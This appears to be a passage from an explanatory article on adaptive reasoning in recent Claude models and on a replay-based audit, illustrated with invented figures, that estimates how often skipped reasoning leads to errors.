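The workaround soon stopped applying to new models. According to Anthropic's *Best practices for using Claude Opus 4.7 with Claude Code*, Opus 4.7, released on April 16, does not support a fixed reasoning budget, and its default effort is "xhigh", one level below max. Later Opus models and all the Fable models also use only adaptive thinking, according to Anthropic's *Model configuration*. The old setting still works on Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6.

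On Opus 5.5, users cannot turn reasoning off either, and the default effort is medium again. Anthropic calibrates the effort scale separately for each model, so this is not simply a return to the setting it regretted. In the company's own tests, Opus 5.5 at medium did at least as well as Opus 5 at high on coding and office work. Users can choose a higher level or type "ultrathink" to ask for deeper reasoning on one turn, but the model still decides how much to reason at each step. Anthropic tells developers to expect the model to skip reasoning on some requests at every effort level, so the behaviour that Cherny described in April as a possible fault is now partly documented.

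### Replaying turns with reasoning forced on

An auditor can test directly whether reasoning would have prevented the errors. The auditor takes a random sample of requests on which the model did not reason, restores the conversation and project files to their state at the time of each request, and runs the request again with reasoning forced on. A grader then checks the answers without knowing which came from the rerun. If the model doesn't know a version number, the grader should count either looking it up or admitting not to know it as right.

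The sample should not come only from sessions that users complained about. It also needs a second replay with reasoning turned off, because a few wrong answers will be corrected by chance. Suppose the sample has 500 requests and the model originally got 50 wrong.

| | Originally wrong (50) | Originally right (450) | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right when rerun without reasoning | 10 | 441 | 451 |
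| Right when rerun with reasoning | 35 | 438 | 473 |

In these invented results, reasoning seems to correct 35 of the 50 errors, but a replay without reasoning would probably have corrected 10 of those anyway, so about 25 are missed escalations. Reasoning also changes three more right answers to wrong ones than the replay without it does, so the net gain is 22 answers, or 4.4 percentage points. Running each request several times would make these estimates less noisy.

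Replaying only Cherny's three examples would not be enough, because even if reasoning corrected all three, the true correction rate for such errors could be as low as 37% (one-sided 95% limit). The auditor could also let some replays run to the end of the task to see how often a later step catches the invented detail without help.

Outsiders can run this test on Opus 4.6, where one setting gives a fixed reasoning budget and another turns reasoning off. They should still check the token counts to confirm that the model reasoned only under the first setting. On Opus 5.5 they cannot make the model reason or stop it from reasoning. They can raise the effort or ask the model to think hard, but either may also change other behaviour.

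A newer obstacle is that Anthropic no longer lets new API accounts edit the messages, tools or instructions around a reasoning block on several recent models, according to its *Preserved thinking*. The restriction, which covers every account on Fable 5.2, is meant to stop competitors from training their models on Claude's reasoning. Anthropic says it still supports legitimate uses with some adjustments, but a replay that alters the earlier conversation may no longer work. Anthropic is therefore in the best position to test its newest models, and a result from Opus 4.6 would not show how often those models skip reasoning they need.
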